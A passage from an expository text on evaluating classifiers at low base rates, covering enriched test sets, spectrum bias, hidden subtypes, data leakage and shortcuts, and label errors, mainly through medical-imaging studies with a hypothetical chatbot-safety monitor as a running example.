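Error rates on a test set of hard cases depend more on how the cases were chosen than on the classifier. One study in Freeman and colleagues' review used only cancers that radiologists had missed in practice. Radiologists reading without AI in the study found 51% of them, which is a poor estimate of the share of all cancers that radiologists find. Hard test sets are useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, or for checking that a classifier handles the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

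### Why evaluators enrich

Ten thousand consecutive cases contain about 50 positives at a base rate of 0.5%, but only about five at 0.05%. At the lower rate, evaluators who want 500 positives have to label about a million cases, which takes more than 33,000 hours at two minutes per case. A German study in Freeman and colleagues' review needed 17,895 mammograms to include 114 cancers. An enriched set of 500 positives and 500 negatives takes far less work. It gives unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity if evaluators draw the positives and the negatives at random from the cases the classifier handles in use.

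Andreassen, Mortensen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, are unusually open about how they enriched their test set. They tested an AI system on 99 biopsies: 19 normal, 20 from each of three grades of abnormal cell growth, and 20 with an early cancer of the glandular cells. Most biopsies in Norwegian screening are normal or of the lowest grade, and the glandular lesions are very rare. A sample of 99 consecutive biopsies would have included too few serious lesions to test, so the researchers searched the archive by diagnosis and took cases in order until they filled each quota. They state that the sample may not be representative, and that a sensitivity based on about 20 cases is uncertain by 17 to 20 percentage points either way.

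The quotas for each category also affect the overall sensitivity. Glandular lesions make up 20 of the 60 serious cases, and the system was less reliable on them. They would be a much smaller share in ordinary screening, so the sensitivity over all 60 is probably too low for that setting. The results for each category are more useful because a laboratory can combine them in the proportions it sees.

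Precision measured on an enriched set is far more misleading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, along with the decisions radiologists had made at the original screening. The radiologists had recalled 238 of these women for more tests, and 232 of those recalled had cancer, a precision of 97%. Precision was this high because the sample left out nearly all the healthy women who were screened. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a base rate of 0.7%, which is typical of breast screening, about 21% of recalled women would have cancer.

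A study of knee scans shows how to separate this effect from a real decline. In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, Aihara, de Barros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find an artery that runs in an unusual place, where a surgeon could injure it. They searched radiology reports for the variant's name and added random controls, which produced a dataset with 37.7% positives, compared with 6.0% in an external test set from another hospital. Sensitivity was nearly the same on the internal and external test sets (97.5% and 97.2%), but precision fell from 98.1% to 66.0%.

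The lower base rate, to which the researchers attribute the fall, explains less than half of it. With the internal sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a precision of about 85% at a base rate of 6.0%. The rest comes from a drop in specificity from 98.9% to 96.9%, which nearly tripled the false-positive rate. Some of that increase may be chance, since the internal test set had only 289 negatives and about three false positives. Published estimates of how common the variant is range from 0.4% to 6%, so the external set is at the top of the range. At 0.4%, the external error rates would give a precision of about 11%.

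### Obvious positives and easy negatives

Enrichment also biases the evaluation when the gathered cases are easier or harder to classify than those the classifier handles in actual use, as in the first section's hypothetical infection test. Researchers call this spectrum bias.

Suppose 10% of harmless chatbot conversations, such as a novelist's questions about poisons, closely resemble positives. Evaluators call these hard negatives. If the invented classifier flags 41% of them and 1% of other harmless conversations, its overall false-positive rate is 5%, as before, and its precision at a base rate of 0.5% is 8.3%. Evaluators who test it only on everyday conversations will measure a false-positive rate of 1% and predict a precision of 31%, while those who use only hard negatives will measure 41% and predict 1%.

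The breast-screening studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed show how much selection methods vary. Of 12 studies, four took women consecutively or at random. These four included 85% of the 131,822 women in the review, and between 0.64% and 1.1% of their participants had cancer. The other eight were enriched, with cancer rates from 7.4% to 73.8%:

- Three took every woman with cancer and a random sample of the others.
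- One took every woman with cancer and chose controls of matching age and breast density.
- Two filled preset quotas, and a radiologist removed images with obvious signs of cancer.
- One applied several rules, including how difficult a case looked.
- One used only the missed cancers described above.

Freeman and colleagues expect that using all the cancers and a random sample of the other cases distorts results less than choosing cases by their appearance. They couldn't measure the effect because the studies didn't adequately report what the original radiologists had seen. Removing obvious cancers makes a test harder, but other ways of selecting cases may make it easier. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the tuberculosis X-rays in manufacturers' collections may show more obvious disease and be of better quality than those taken in clinics.

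Even random sampling within each class has a weakness, because someone must first identify the positives. Aihara and colleagues found most of theirs through radiology reports, so a radiologist had already noticed the artery. But their network was partly meant to catch cases that radiologists overlook, and those may be harder for a network too. A chatbot company has the same problem if it collects positives from user complaints or an older monitor's flags. It can also label a random sample of unflagged conversations, but at a low base rate it will have to label many to find a few positives.

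### Dangerous subtypes inside a good average

A test set can perfectly match the cases a classifier is used on and still hide a serious failure. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

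Because 80% of the positives had a drain, the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, for whom detection mattered most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a class contains distinct unlabelled subtypes and the common ones dominate the average. They describe the chest-drain case as extreme. It arose partly because the network could take a shortcut and recognise the drain instead of the disease.

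They found a milder version of the problem in a network that detects hip fractures, where there was no such obvious shortcut. The network caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they barely affected the overall figure.

Evaluators can guard against this by naming the important subtypes before testing. People who know the subject list the kinds of positive case that are rare, hard to see, especially harmful or already dealt with. The evaluators then gather enough cases of each subtype and set a minimum sensitivity for each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that only the test set needs subtype labels, so evaluators don't have to relabel a large training set.

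Suppose a classifier screens conversations for planned violence, and 2% of the positives concern attacks meant to kill many people. A random sample would contain too few of these especially dangerous cases, so the evaluators collect 100 of them and add 400 ordinary positives.

| Subtype | Share of positives in use | Test cases | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planned violence | 98% | 400 | 365 | 91% |
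| Planned mass killing | 2% | 100 | 29 | 29% |

Weighted by the shares in use, average sensitivity is still 90%. The unweighted figure for all 500 cases is 79%, which doesn't describe the classifier's performance on either subtype or in use. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier needs to see the 29% figure. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted 92 experts on AI for surgical video and recommend defining failure criteria in advance that rule out deployment regardless of the averages. Sensitivity for mass killing below a set minimum would be one such criterion. Evaluators can do the same for negatives by reporting the false-positive rate for novelists, security researchers or any other group that a false alarm would harm.

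An evaluation also needs separate results for the different conditions under which a classifier operates. Reinke and colleagues reanalysed a competition in which algorithms outlined surgical instruments in video frames. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. Instruments crossed in only 260 of the 2,231 frames, but in those frames the typical algorithm's median score was 0.34 lower than over all frames, and one algorithm's was 0.52 lower.

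A list made in advance covers only the subtypes that someone thought of. Nobody had listed chest drains until the radiologist reviewed the network's errors, and such a review can also miss a subtype with very few cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering, in which a program groups images that the network represents in similar ways. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% of the group with few errors, so a person comparing the groups could have spotted the difference. On limb X-rays, the groups didn't clearly separate the known subtypes. Researchers are still developing automatic searches like this, as in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026). These searches produce candidate subtypes for a person to check, and useful ones can be added to the list for the next test.

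### People miss more when positives are rare

People change their threshold depending on how common positives are, while software keeps the same one. This difference matters whenever a test compares a classifier with people or measures how well the two work together.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists took part, with each case read by one of them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

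The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven were visible. False alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that the radiologists became more willing to call a case positive when they saw more positives.

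The laboratory readers also knew that no patient depended on them, so the base rate was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made the readers less careful. An earlier laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, gives stronger evidence that rarity itself matters. Participants searched images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them, and missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. They weren't radiologists reading real scans, but the increase in misses was similar to the one in the hospital.

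Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found an even larger difference when new radiologists read their set of 758 mammograms, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later.

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half the cases positive | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI, half the cases positive | 75% | 86% |

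The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and on its own it flagged 69% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%. It seems to have moved the study radiologists back towards the way people read in a clinic, which would explain why they missed more cancers with AI in the last two rows. Radiologists who already read that way might find more cancers with the same AI. The study can't confirm this, since the original radiologists were different people and had information that the study radiologists lacked, such as biopsy history.

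An enriched study of people working with AI estimates how the AI affects readers who see many positives. Weighting the results to a realistic base rate corrects the proportion of positives, but the readers still made their decisions on the enriched set. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had radiologists review first readings by an AI or a colleague for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. After weighting to a base rate of 0.6%, they estimated that the process would recall 20.8% of women when the AI read first and 16.8% when a colleague did. For comparison, Freeman and colleagues put the false-positive rate in real screening programmes at 2% in Denmark, 3% in the UK and 11% in the United States.

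The same effect may help explain conflicting results in Freeman and colleagues' review. In five small laboratory studies, every AI system was more accurate than a single radiologist. In three larger studies that used radiologists' original decisions from the clinic, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate. In one of the laboratory studies, radiologists flagged about a third of the healthy women, three times the rate in American practice, so an AI system that outperformed them might not outperform radiologists in the clinic.

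Evaluators can avoid much of this by adding known cases to people's normal work at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did. Adding enough to make positives seem common would change the behaviour evaluators want to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding targets to a simulated breast screening task helped participants find more of them, but nearly tripled false alarms in one experiment. People who check a chatbot monitor's flags probably respond to rarity too, so a trial in which half the flags are correct may not predict their performance well when only one in 12 is.

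### Current practice

Breast-screening research has improved since 2021, when Freeman and colleagues found no study that had measured AI accuracy prospectively in screening practice. The 2025 review *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* covers 31 studies with more than two million examinations, including randomised trials such as a large Swedish one, but some of its accuracy estimates still come from enriched sets.

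Surgical AI is further behind. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. The median test set had 22 videos and the smallest had two, too few to show how an algorithm handles a rare complication. Only 47% of the papers explicitly reported a test set that the developers had left untouched until the end, and another 37% were unclear about whether they had one. If developers keep adjusting an algorithm until it does well on the test cases, its score no longer shows how it handles new ones. Most papers (59%) didn't fully report the size of their datasets.

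Reinke and colleagues repeated the check on 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found no general improvement. The share of papers that didn't make clear whether the test set was untouched had doubled to 74%. One person did the second check with a simpler procedure, so part of that increase may reflect a difference in judgement.

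## Checking a test set for leakage and shortcuts

Even a test set that nobody touched during development can give a misleading score. One cause is leakage, where the training or test data contain information that wouldn't be available in real use, such as a second scan of a test patient among the training cases. Another is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is unrelated to the target property, like the chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays. Both usually come from how people assemble datasets. Enriched test sets are especially vulnerable because their positives and negatives often come from different places. Evaluators can find many of these problems by examining the data before they run the classifier.

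### Sources with different base rates

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The base rate of pneumonia differed greatly between the three systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
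| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

One network was trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, even though it was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH test images alone. On images from Indiana, which were not used in training, its AUROC was 0.815.

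AUROC measures how often a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, counting ties as half. If both images come from the same hospital, the network has to use signs of pneumonia to rank them correctly. If they come from different hospitals, it can usually rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital with more pneumonia. About 91% of the positives came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negatives came from NIH. A rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

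Pooling also distorted the error rates. When the researchers set the threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of positives, specificity was 70.6% on the pooled images, but 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. Putting the pooled rates into the precision formula gives a precision of 3.2% at Indiana's base rate, but the measured precision was 1.3%.

Neural networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Another network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source, so cropping out the markers wouldn't have hidden it. Using images from a single hospital doesn't help either. A third network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency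 patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only after looking through the images by hand.

Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal base rates cause the problem by building five collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the scores for ranking by hospital alone are calculated from the hospitals' pneumonia rates using the averaging rule above. The researchers measured the other scores.

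| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the two rates grew, the networks scored better at the hospitals they had trained on but not in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 positives, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance, but the rise at the training hospitals is far too large to be. Every collection had the same number of pneumonia patients, so the improvement most likely came from the link between hospital and disease.

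AUROC doesn't depend on the overall base rate of a test set, but differences in base rate between its sources can still inflate the score. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting results for each source separately or sampling so that every source has the same share of positives. Neither step removes differences in how images look from one hospital to another. A network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH.

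### Positives and negatives from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of patients with the disease. Many took their positives from one collection and their negatives from another, so the base rate was 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, and ranking images by source alone would have given an AUROC of 1.

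DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, repeated this approach to see what such networks learn. Their positives came from an existing collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH images. The networks did well on held-out images from those collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

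The researchers then edited the X-rays to find out which cues mattered. They swapped the left/right body markers between one COVID-19-positive image and one negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million and divided the odds in the positive image by about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Because only the marker changed, this is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance at a new hospital, which could have many causes.

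Taking both classes from one region reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) combined COVID-19 images from Germany with NIH images of other pneumonia. Even though they had cropped the images to the lungs to remove letters and arrows, their network had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked positives below negatives, so the cues it had learned were misleading in the new data. When both classes came from Valencia, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

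Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the whole field in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and examined in detail the 61 with adequate documentation (62 in the journal version). They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested models only on data from the same source as the training data. Another 13 reported an external test, but in one of these the external dataset contained the training images.

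Some papers on COVID-19 diagnosis used children as the patients without the disease. The children in one popular dataset were one to five years old, according to Ben Ahmed and colleagues, while the average COVID-19 patient was over 40. In Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, Roberts says a model trained on such data would be useful only for telling children from adults.

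An external test would expose that shortcut if the new hospital's patients were all adults, but it can miss others. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If staff everywhere tend to image sicker patients from front to back, a network that relies on this cue would pass the external test but tell doctors little that the staff didn't already know when they chose the position.

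The same fault can arise in a test of the hypothetical classifier for chatbot conversations. If the test's positive examples come from staff posing as attackers and its negative examples from ordinary users, the classifier may reach 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity only because it recognises how the staff write. The precision formula can't correct for this, because it uses both rates as inputs.

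### Duplicates and shared patients

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) audited three public collections of brain MRI scans that researchers use to develop tumour classifiers. Published accuracies on such collections often exceed 98%. The audit looked for three faults and found all of them in the most widely used collection, which is officially split into 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images.

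| Fault | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same scan is in training and test | Correlation between shrunken images | 28.8% of test images |
| The same patient is in training and test | Patient numbers from the original release | 95.5% of the test images they could trace |
| The source predicts the label | A model that reads only file headers | 0.959 balanced accuracy |

Every duplicate in this collection had been resized or saved again in a different form, so a search for identical files would have missed them all. Vangala and colleagues therefore shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and calculated the correlation between every test image and every training image. They counted a pair as duplicates if the correlation was at least 0.98, which gave 460 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Raising the threshold to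 0.995 still gave 432, so the count hardly depends on the exact threshold.

They also tried a perceptual hash, a common tool that reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes. It flagged 63% of the brain test images. To check this result, they ran the hash on a collection of chest X-rays in which they had found no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of those test images. Scans of the same body part look alike, and the hash was too coarse to distinguish copies from other similar scans. The correlation method flagged none of the 624 chest X-rays. Without this control, the researchers might have reported more than twice as many duplicates as they later found.

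Duplicates between datasets can also invalidate an external test. In the audit, 82.9% of the images in one collection also appear in the larger, most widely used collection. A study that trains on all of the larger collection and uses the smaller one for "external validation" is mostly testing on its own training images.

Patients who appear in both the training and test sets are harder to find. An MRI scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices through a tumour are different images with nearly the same content. Varoquaux and Cheplygina warn that an algorithm can then learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. The public brain collections had no patient numbers, so Vangala and colleagues matched the images to an earlier release that had them. That release has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. If four fifths of the slices are randomly assigned to training,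 a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has a 0.2 to the power of 12 chance, or about four in a billion, of having none of the other 12 in training.

The researchers could trace only 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of these (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set. The overlap among the other 1,399 images, about seven-eighths of the test set, is unknown.

Separating patients between training and test sets may still leave another overlap. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined tests for models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. Many of the slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive whose slide identifiers include codes for the patient and the institution. One popular training set included 83.1% of the patients in its own official test set and every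 patient in another test set that other researchers had used to measure performance on new data.

Another dataset had no overlap between training and test patients, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training slides. Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and Zhang and colleagues could identify the institution from the output of two standard image-processing networks, with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980. The test is therefore a useful measure of performance on new patients from the same laboratories, but it can't predict performance at a new laboratory.

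### Baselines that cannot see the content

In the brain collection, the images without tumours come from one source and the images with tumours from others. To measure how closely source and label were linked, Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on file properties such as dimensions, size and compression settings, without any image content. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 0.967 on the same task, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

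Cropping, resizing and compression leave traces in the pixels, which the networks could have learned even though they couldn't read the file headers and received every image at the same size. The header result shows that recognising the source would be almost enough to do well on this test, but not how much each network relied on it. Vangala and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced one network's predictions, and found that about 28% of the influence came from outside the brain. This is consistent with the network using traces of the source, but Zech and colleagues point out that such maps are imprecise.

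The chest X-ray control shows why the baseline should be trained on the training cases and tested on the actual test cases. Within the training images, file headers predicted the label with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. On the official test images, the same approach scored 0.496, no better than chance. A network could have learned this shortcut from the training images, but the shortcut would not have helped it on the test images.

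A month later, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, applied several baselines of this kind to six public mammography datasets. They set a rule that if any baseline had an AUROC above 0.60, training should stop and someone should investigate the data.

The worst result came from a dataset where the label is a radiologist's rating of how suspicious a breast looks. Image dimensions alone predicted the rating with an AUROC of 1.00 in one copy and 0.979 in a public archive. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one, probably because someone had exported the two groups separately. Developers usually resize all images to a common size, but even after resizing, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still predicted the rating with an AUROC of 0.847 in the public archive.

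Another dataset passed the dimensions check because all its images are the same size, but it combines two collections. In one, 50.9% of the breasts have cancer, and in the other 98.4%. Predicting cancer from the collection alone gives an AUROC of 0.775, the same shortcut as in Zech and colleagues' pooled hospitals. Toufah and colleagues dropped the second collection, and the rest passed their checks on dimensions and texture. They later tried the serial number in the patient identifier as a predictor and got an AUROC of 0.993, because the records run in long blocks with the same diagnosis.

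A network given only the image has no access to the serial number. But if the numbers follow the date of the scan, a change of equipment might make the blocks distinguishable in the images. Nobody has tested this. The remaining collection had met every criterion the researchers set beforehand, but it failed the next one they thought of, so passing such checks is weak evidence that a test set is free of leakage and shortcuts.

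Their evidence is weaker for a third dataset, where image dimensions had an average AUROC of 0.654 over 20 random splits. The researchers chose that average after seeing the results, and the AUROC was below 0.60 on two of the dataset's official splits. In these film scans, image size may also reflect breast size, so it may be relevant to diagnosis. The researchers didn't measure how much any of these faults changes a real classifier's score. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two are named on a patent application for checking input data, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Others can easily check the most serious results using only the image dimensions or the label file.

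### Why removing duplicates can leave the score unchanged

Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the brain test images had near-duplicates in the training set. They removed all 460 of these test images and tested the nine networks again. Average balanced accuracy over the four classes rose by 0.009. The networks that scored above 0.9 changed by at most 0.003.

The researchers offer three possible explanations. The duplicated images may be no easier than the others, or even harder, since the weakest networks improved most when those images were removed. The networks may not have trained for long enough to memorise individual images. Or the shortcuts may make the task so easy that memorising an image brings no further benefit. The researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations using two models that had not trained on the collections, one specialised in biomedical images and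 one general-purpose. The attempt failed because the duplicated images were easier than the rest for the biomedical model but harder for the general-purpose one.

The stable score after the duplicates were removed does not show that they had done no harm or that the test was sound, because the two groups of test images being compared share the remaining faults. The 1,140 images left still come from the same sources as the training images, and many probably show the same patients. If a network recognises sources, it will do equally well on both groups, and the difference between their scores will be close to zero however large the effect of the shortcut is.

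The networks also did fairly well on the 559 images left in the smaller collection after every overlap was removed, losing only 0.03 on average. This is only slightly reassuring, because that collection supplied part of the training data and its remaining images may carry the same traces. A convincing external test would need scans of people with and without tumours from a hospital that contributed to none of these collections.

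In the tissue-slide tests, Zhang and colleagues found that a model correctly answered 65.9% of 325 items from patients in its training data and 62.1% of 58 items from new patients. With only 58 items from new patients, this 3.8-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a rough 95% interval runs from −10 to +17 points. The gap was in the same direction in all four comparisons, but these overlap, and the largest gap, 7.5 points, came from a smaller subset with only 14 items from new patients.

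Published scores don't closely follow the overlap between training and test patients. On one of the tests, a model whose training data shared no patients with the test scored 81.2%, while another with 94.3% overlap scored 46.5%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that leakage is harmless. But nobody can estimate the damage from the size of the overlap, or correct a score by subtracting a standard amount.

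### A procedure for evaluators

Evaluators should first divide the cases into training and test sets, keeping all of one patient's images in the same set. For a chatbot classifier, they should group conversations by user, or by script if testers wrote many conversations from the same one. If there are enough sources, all the cases from each source should also stay in one set, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for the institutions that supply tissue slides. Evaluators need to check for overlap again whenever they merge datasets. Toufah and colleagues describe a mammography dataset with separate official splits for two kinds of abnormality. Neither split has a patient in both the training and test sets, but combining the splits puts 31 patients in both.

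Next, evaluators can search for near-duplicates between the training cases and every test set, including external ones. They should run the same search on a similar collection known to have no duplicates, and adjust the method if it flags many cases there. This control is as necessary for conversations as for scans, since two unrelated conversations may share a standard greeting and a long disclaimer. Publishing the lists of training and test files also helps other researchers repeat the search.

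The baseline that isn't given the content takes minutes to run, and Vangala and colleagues consider it the most valuable of their recommendations. Its inputs can include dimensions, file size, source and record number for images, or length, time of day, language and account type for conversations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more specialised version, in which each network detects a single cue. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positives and negatives in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

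Evaluators should choose the limit for these baselines before they see the results. The limit of 0.60 that Toufah and colleagues used is a convention, and one of the datasets that passed would have failed at 0.55. A high score doesn't always indicate a fault in the data. In one of their datasets, age alone predicts cancer with an AUROC of about 0.68, which reflects a real difference in risk among the patients. They reported this and continued the study, but a classifier still has to do better than age alone before evaluators can conclude that it uses the mammogram.

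If a baseline finds a cue, the most informative test uses cases where the cue is absent or equally common in both classes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images (2022)* reports that networks that detect collapsed lungs performed worse on two public datasets after the researchers excluded images with chest drains. Toufah and colleagues cite a study of hip fractures in which a network did no better than chance once researchers balanced fracture risk in the test set across patient characteristics and hospital processes. For the chatbot classifier, evaluators could collect positives and negatives from the same channel, or ask the staff who write the attacks to write harmless conversations too.

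A classifier can do worse on such cases even if it doesn't use the shortcut. Patients without a chest drain may have smaller collapses that are harder to see, so a network that ignored drains could also do worse on them. Changing only the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, separates the two explanations. If moving a marker or rewriting a conversation in another style changes the classifier's score, the classifier depends on that cue.

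## Checking the reference labels

Evaluators score a classifier against reference labels, which they treat as true. People, laboratories or programs produce these labels and get some wrong. A few wrong labels have little effect when half the cases are positive, but when positives are rare, wrong positive labels can outnumber correct ones.

### Label errors at low base rates

Suppose a labelling process has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and evaluators use its labels to score a perfect classifier on 100,000 cases.

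| Base rate | Positives labelled positive | Negatives labelled positive | Measured sensitivity of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 495 | 995 | 33% |
| 0.05% | about 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |

At a base rate of 0.5%, a perfect classifier flags exactly the 500 cases that are actually positive. But 1,490 cases are labeled positive, and the classifier flags only 495 of them. The other 995 are negatives mislabeled as positive, so they are wrongly counted as misses.

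The invented classifier would also have a measured sensitivity of 33%. It flags 90% of the 495 correctly labelled positives and 5% of the 995 wrongly labelled negatives, again about 495 in total. The two classifiers would therefore look the same on sensitivity, but their measured specificity would still differ, at 95% for the invented classifier and almost 100% for the other.

This calculation assumes that the classifier and the labels err independently. If they make the same mistakes, the score is too high instead. A classifier that reproduced every label error would appear perfect, even though only a third of its flags would be correct. Developers risk this when the training and test labels come from the same process.

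A change in base rate alone doesn't affect measured sensitivity and specificity if the reference labels are correct, but it does if they are imperfect. According to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, the error in measured sensitivity is largest at low prevalence and the error in measured specificity at high prevalence. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) found similar problems with other common metrics in simulations and warned that even small label errors can cause a large bias.

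Enriching the test set doesn't remove the problem, because if evaluators draw 500 cases with positive labels from this stream, about 334 will actually be negative. A better remedy is to review every positive label again. At two minutes per case, the 1,490 reviews take about 50 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the whole stream. If the second review is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, only about ten of the 995 wrong positive labels remain, and a perfect classifier's measured sensitivity rises to 98%. Reviewing only the labels that the classifier disagrees with would bias the evaluation, because each correction would turn a disagreement into an agreement and the score could only go up.

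### Where labels come from

Many medical image datasets take their labels from radiologists' written reports, because software can read 100,000 reports cheaply. The pneumonia labels that Zech and colleagues used came from three processes. A rule-based program read the NIH reports, and curators read the Indiana reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. The labelling may therefore account for some of the large difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals.

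The researchers checked the program that labelled Mount Sinai's radiology reports on only 122 reports, too few to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 97%. Hernias were too rare to train the program to detect them, so the researchers labelled a report positive for hernia if it contained the word "hernia", which would also include reports that said "no hernia". Even a program that read every report correctly would mislabel cases where the radiologist had missed a finding.

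Having an expert label each case directly avoids reading errors, but experts often disagree. Foody cites disagreement rates of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so 25% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 12.5%. The error rate may be lower on an ordinary stream with many easy cases.

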